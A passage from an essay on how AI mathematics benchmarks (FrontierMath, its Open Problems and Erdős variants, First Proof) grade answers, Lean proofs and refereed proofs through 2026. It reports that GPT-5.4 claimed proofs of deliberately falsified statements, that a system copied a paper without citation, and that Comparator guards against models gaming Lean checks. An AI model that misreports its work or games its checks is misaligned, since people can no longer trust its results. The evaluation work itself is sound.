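This progress shows that models good at answers can learn to write proofs, despite the early failures. It does not refute the third premise, because two skills can improve together over time without one predicting the other well. Children's height and vocabulary both grow with age, but the tallest ten-year-olds do not necessarily know the most words. The fair comparison is between models of the same period, and the gaps between those models persisted into 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on answers but 21 points lower on proofs, though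 the USAMO has only six problems and *Beyond Benchmarks* warns against ranking models on such small sets.

The way companies trained their models also suggests that finding answers and writing proofs are partly separate skills. Epoch AI attributed the early weakness in proofs to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs. A program can easily check a number but not a proof in ordinary language. Google used both its proof and answer benchmarks to develop the model that won gold, so the model's proofs probably did not improve automatically as its answers did.

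### Ranking models, predicting proofs and measuring research

In this debate, people often conflate three claims about a FrontierMath score: that it ranks models correctly, that it predicts how well they write proofs, and that it measures their ability to do research. The evidence for each claim is quite different.

The claim about order is the strongest. Even Matolcsi thought that o3-mini's lead over Claude 3.7 on FrontierMath probably reflected a real difference in mathematical ability. The olympiad results of 2025 suggest that a large gap in answer scores usually means a gap in the same direction on proofs, though a small gap means little. FrontierMath is also becoming less able to distinguish the best models, since AI had solved every Tier 4 problem at least once by September 2026, according to Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

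Predicting proof ability is harder, because no stable rule converts a FrontierMath score into a proof score. For example, Glazer forecast an easy gold for a model at 25%. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think later scored 29% on Tiers 1-3 but only 37.6% on Luong and colleagues' hard proof problems. That was far better than o3-mini's proofs, though far short of an easy gold. A high score in 2026 is a safer sign of proof ability than the same score in early 2025, mainly because developers have since trained models to write proofs.

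The claim about research is the weakest, and Epoch AI itself cautioned that FrontierMath questions "aren't a direct representation of actual math research". AI now produces research results. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes dozens of open problems solved within a few months and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. But the proofs are the evidence for that ability, which nobody could have inferred from a benchmark score. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of Tier 4 but only 3% of the open problems in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom), which it had to settle in Lean.

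Being able to write good proofs is not enough for research either. The MathArena team altered statements from recent papers to make them false, then asked models to prove them. GPT-5.4, which scored 95% on the USAMO, claimed to have a proof in 62% of cases. FrontierMath cannot detect this fault because it does not penalise wrong answers.

The same score can also mean different things for people and models. Epoch AI gave 23 FrontierMath problems to eight teams of strong mathematics students and subject experts, who had four and a half hours and internet access. The average team solved 19%, and o4-mini solved 22%, a difference of less than one problem. Many people on those teams could presumably write a sound proof, but o4-mini scored zero on four of the six problems in the USAMO study that same spring.

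## Other ways to mark research mathematics

Epoch's rule restricts FrontierMath to problems with a short answer that somebody already knows. Three tests from 2026 relax it in different ways. FrontierMath: Open Problems keeps the verifier but has no answer key. FrontierMath Erdős accepts proofs written in Lean. In First Proof, expert referees read proofs written in ordinary language.

### How a program can check an unsolved problem

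Open Problems began in early 2026 with 14 problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve, and it had grown to 50 by the end of July. A model submits a mathematical object or an algorithm, and a verifier written for that problem tests it.

Epoch AI's *Inverse Galois* sets out one of the best-known questions, which is to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose Galois group is M23 and whose coefficients are whole numbers of fewer than 100 digits. A polynomial's Galois group consists of the permutations of its roots that preserve every equation with rational coefficients relating them. For most polynomials of degree 23, the group contains all 23! permutations, about 2.6 × 10²². M23 contains only 10,200,960, so the roots must be related in a very unusual way.

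A program can test a candidate without knowing any solution, because software such as the algebra system Magma can calculate a Galois group. A cruder test shows why checking a candidate is so much easier than finding a solution. It factors the polynomial modulo any prime except the few that divide its discriminant. The degrees of the factors are the cycle lengths of some permutation in the Galois group. No permutation in M23 fixes one root and moves the other 22 in a single cycle, so a polynomial that splits into factors of degrees 1 and 22 cannot have M23 as its Galois group. Repeating this with a few dozen primes eliminates almost any candidate picked at random.

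Other questions require a construction that works for every positive integer, which no program could confirm case by case. For these, Epoch AI asks for an algorithm and runs it on large integers for which nobody knows a construction and a search would take too long. One pilot problem requires a network of 4n − 2 points. Any two joined points must share fewer than n − 1 neighbours, and any two unjoined points must have fewer than n other points joined to neither. A program can check a proposed network by counting these points for each pair. An algorithm that succeeds on several large, unsolved cases very probably works in general, but the check doesn't prove it.

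### Solutions so far and the questions that do not fit

The first AI solution came in March 2026, when Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve a problem from the mathematician Will Brian. Brian and Paul Larson had published it as a conjecture in 2019, and Brian had tried several times since then to settle it without success. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, three other models could solve it at least some of the time. The problem was in the lowest of the benchmark's four tiers of importance, and Epoch removed it in July, judging it not notable enough.

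Solutions to two more prominent problems followed in August. *The Mathieu Group M23 Is a Galois Group over Q*, by Huang, Jackson and colleagues, gave an explicit polynomial for M23, the last of the 26 sporadic simple groups (the finite simple groups that belong to no infinite family) without one. A verifier can confirm the polynomial but not who had the idea. The team had worked with AI and could not clearly separate its ideas from their own, so Epoch AI credited the solution to humans. It provisionally credited AI with the Hadamard matrix of order 668, which a researcher at Anthropic had reported as the work of three people and Claude. In September it added a "human + AI" label and applied it to several problems. At least three problems had been solved by then, counting Brian's, but the number solved by AI depends on how one counts collaborations.

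Verifiers are easy to run but take a lot of expert work to write. Epoch's main expense is paying mathematicians, and it sells access to the verifiers to recover some of the money. OpenAI is the only buyer so far. A mathematician also confirms each accepted solution before Epoch adds it to the main count.

Epoch AI concedes in *About FrontierMath* that the need for a verifier biases the selection of problems. The problems ask for concrete objects or algorithms and lean towards combinatorics and number theory, and very many important questions cannot be included. Often a program can test an object that a model has found but cannot confirm that no such object exists. Epoch's rough guess is that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution that a verifier could accept.

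In Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary*, Dan Romik, a member of the project's editorial board, gives the example that the format would suit a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis but not a proof. Open Problems therefore could not have marked the proof that AI helped produce in November 2026.

### Proofs and disproofs in Lean

FrontierMath Erdős requires a model to prove or disprove conjectures. Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues the questions of the mathematician Paul Erdős, 652 of which were open in August 2026. From these he chose 68 conjectures that he considered especially difficult and interesting. A model gets one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It gets no credit for correctly guessing whether a conjecture is true without a proof.

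Lean's core, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. To prevent cheating, Adamczewski and Bloom also use a program called Comparator. It compiles the submission in isolation, confirms that the theorem is identical to Epoch's version, allows only Lean's three standard axioms and runs the proof through the kernel again. A model that left a gap, or redefined a term to make the conjecture trivial, would fail.

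At launch, GPT-6 Astra settled 2 of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. The other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, settled none. The two successes cost $218 and $247 and took about 15 hours each. Adamczewski and Burnham then gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets, and it settled three more. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

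One of the extra solutions disproved a conjecture by Erdős. He had asked since 1931 how small the largest member of a set of n positive whole numbers can be if all its subsets have different sums. The powers of two up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ have this property, and the best earlier construction brought the largest member down to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that it could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra proved that it can fall below any fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, however small, if n is large enough. A program could easily check one such set, but no single set refutes the conjecture, so this problem suits a proof format better than the format of Open Problems.

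By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI had counted 17 of the 68 problems as solved, with or without AI. Many of the solutions came from results OpenAI released that month. These do not count towards any model's score because OpenAI did not work under the benchmark's limits, but they suggest that the launch scores understated what AI could soon do with these problems.

### How well the case against Lean has lasted

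Epoch AI considered using Lean for Open Problems but rejected it, arguing that many fields lacked foundations in Lean, so a model might be unable to express its solution even if it could express the question. Epoch also feared that models would exploit obscure bugs. It later added that it wanted to measure mathematical ability separately from formalisation, the skill of translating an argument into Lean.

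Gaps in Lean's library were a serious obstacle to formalizing proofs as late as the summer of 2026. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, the written proof took 18 pages, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. Adamczewski and Burnham attribute most of the difference to one deep result that the library did not yet contain.

That obstacle shrank quickly in the autumn. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic's AI agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in some 13 million lines, and that by November the company could do it in 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math formalised a huge algebraic geometry textbook and the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages. Someone also formalised Harald Helfgott's proof, announced in 2013, that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three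 primes. The proof had grown to more than 500 pages, and Lean confirmed it was correct, which would have taken human readers a very long time. A model taking FrontierMath Erdős doesn't automatically benefit, because it works offline with Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and must recreate any result that Mathlib lacks.

The objection about mixing two skills has held up better. djbinder estimates that AI companies spent about $110 on average to solve an open problem and $940 to formalise a solution. These estimates are highly uncertain and rest on 9 solutions and 49 formalisations. Costs also vary enormously, with the cheapest formalisation taking about a hundredth of the average computation. Still, $300 would quite often be enough for a model to find a proof but not to write it in Lean. Even OpenAI supplied complete Lean proofs for only 42% of its October results, by Leech and colleagues'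 count. GPT-6 Astra's 3% is therefore best read as a lower limit on the share of these conjectures it could settle at that price.

Fear of bugs now looks like the weakest reason. Comparator blocks the known ways of cheating, and Adamczewski and Burnham assume Lean still has bugs but expect false acceptances to be exceedingly rare. Epoch has had more trouble with its own verifiers. In July it dropped two problems because their verifiers could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. One was to find an algorithm that decides whether a knot can be untied by changing a single crossing, which Epoch had presented at the pilot's launch as a potential breakthrough.

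The Lean statement may still differ from the question mathematicians meant to ask. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang et al., 2026) stresses that a checked proof establishes only the formal statement. When OpenAI released its results, nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems. For FrontierMath Erdős, AI wrote 18 of the 68 statements and Bloom reviewed them. A mistake in one of these statements would do the same damage as a badly worded FrontierMath problem, but the statements are public and fairly short, so outsiders are much more likely to find it.

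### Expert referees

First Proof has referees judge proofs instead of marking answers automatically, so the answer to a problem can be as simple as yes or no. Its organisers collect problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but not yet published. Each problem therefore has a known solution that no model could have memorised.

The first batch, in February 2026, was an informal trial in which the organisers published ten problems, let anyone work on them for a week and did no formal grading. Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*, credited OpenAI with solving five. Public models did worse. The Sociable reported that they produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Daniel Litt estimated that all the models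 together had solved about eight, while also producing "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Some solutions were nearly impossible to check, and Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences noted that it could be hard to tell how much people had helped.

For the second batch, in June, the organisers ran the systems themselves. In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), thirty referees graded 39 solutions from four systems without knowing which system had written which. Two or three referees read each solution, and it passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Seven of the 10 problems had a passing solution from at least one system. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost $117 for the whole set, while the three academic systems, which call models many times and check their work, cost between about $1,000 and $4,800.

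The referees could reward work that a script or Lean would have scored as zero. One problem asked for which probabilities p a certain inequality always holds, and its authors had only a partial answer. ProofCouncil, a system built by members of the IMProofBench team, proved the inequality for a new family of values. It missed the connection central to the authors' solution, but the referees judged its result correct and novel and gave it a pass.

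The referees also found faults that no script would detect. On a problem about Möbius bands, ProofCouncil adapted a published paper by Richard Schwartz without citing it, in places line by line and with the same labels. The proof still passed because correctness came first, although the referees thought that a journal would probably have rejected a human author's paper for this. Lean would also have accepted the proof. It would, however, have caught the gaps in other solutions, which explained routine steps carefully but were vague about the hardest one, or cited papers that did not contain the claimed result.

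In October 2026, thirty reviewers graded a third batch of ten problems, scoring correctness, exposition and attribution separately. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) explains that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, with 0 for a blank and 0.5 as the pass mark. If a wrong proof loses a full point and a right one earns one, submitting raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above one half. FrontierMath gives models no such reason to leave a problem blank. Siege, a system from Anthropic, left five problems blank and passed three of the other five.

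According to First Proof (2026), ProofCouncil solved 9 of the 10 problems for $1,888, and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved 7 for $36. The two extra problems cost over $900 each. MerLean, another academic system, solved 4. Humanize, built on a model that anyone can download, cost about $2,000 and solved none. Each problem was solved by at least one system. The writing was weaker than the mathematics. Only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions had adequate citations, compared with 7 of ProofCouncil's, and a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative scores for exposition.

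GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of Tier 4, 70% of First Proof's third batch and 3% of FrontierMath Erdős. Differences in difficulty probably explain most of that spread. First Proof's problems had known solutions of at most 12 pages, while Bloom's conjectures had been open for decades. A batch of ten problems is also too small to separate systems with similar scores.

Refereeing is too slow to repeat for every new model. The second batch needed thirty experts to mark 39 solutions, whereas a script can mark thousands of attempts in a single study. Refereeing also leaves some parts of research untested. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving things, but they have no concrete proposal for testing whether a model can do so.

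| Test | What the marker checks | Resistance to guessing | Cost of marking | Mathematics left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–4 | A final answer, usually against a key | Strong against blind guesses, weaker against heuristic shortcuts | Almost nothing per attempt, but experts must prepare and check every key | Proofs, and questions without one exact answer |
| FrontierMath: Open Problems | Whether an object or algorithm has the required property | Very strong if search is hopeless | Little per attempt, but each problem needs its own verifier | Most general proofs, and proofs that no such object exists |
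| FrontierMath Erdős | A proof or disproof in Lean | Nearly complete, because every step must hold | Little per attempt, but the model must pay to formalise its proof | Questions that are hard to state with Mathlib's definitions |
| First Proof | A written proof, with its exposition and citations | Very strong if referees catch the gaps | About thirty experts per batch | Long proofs and unsolved problems |
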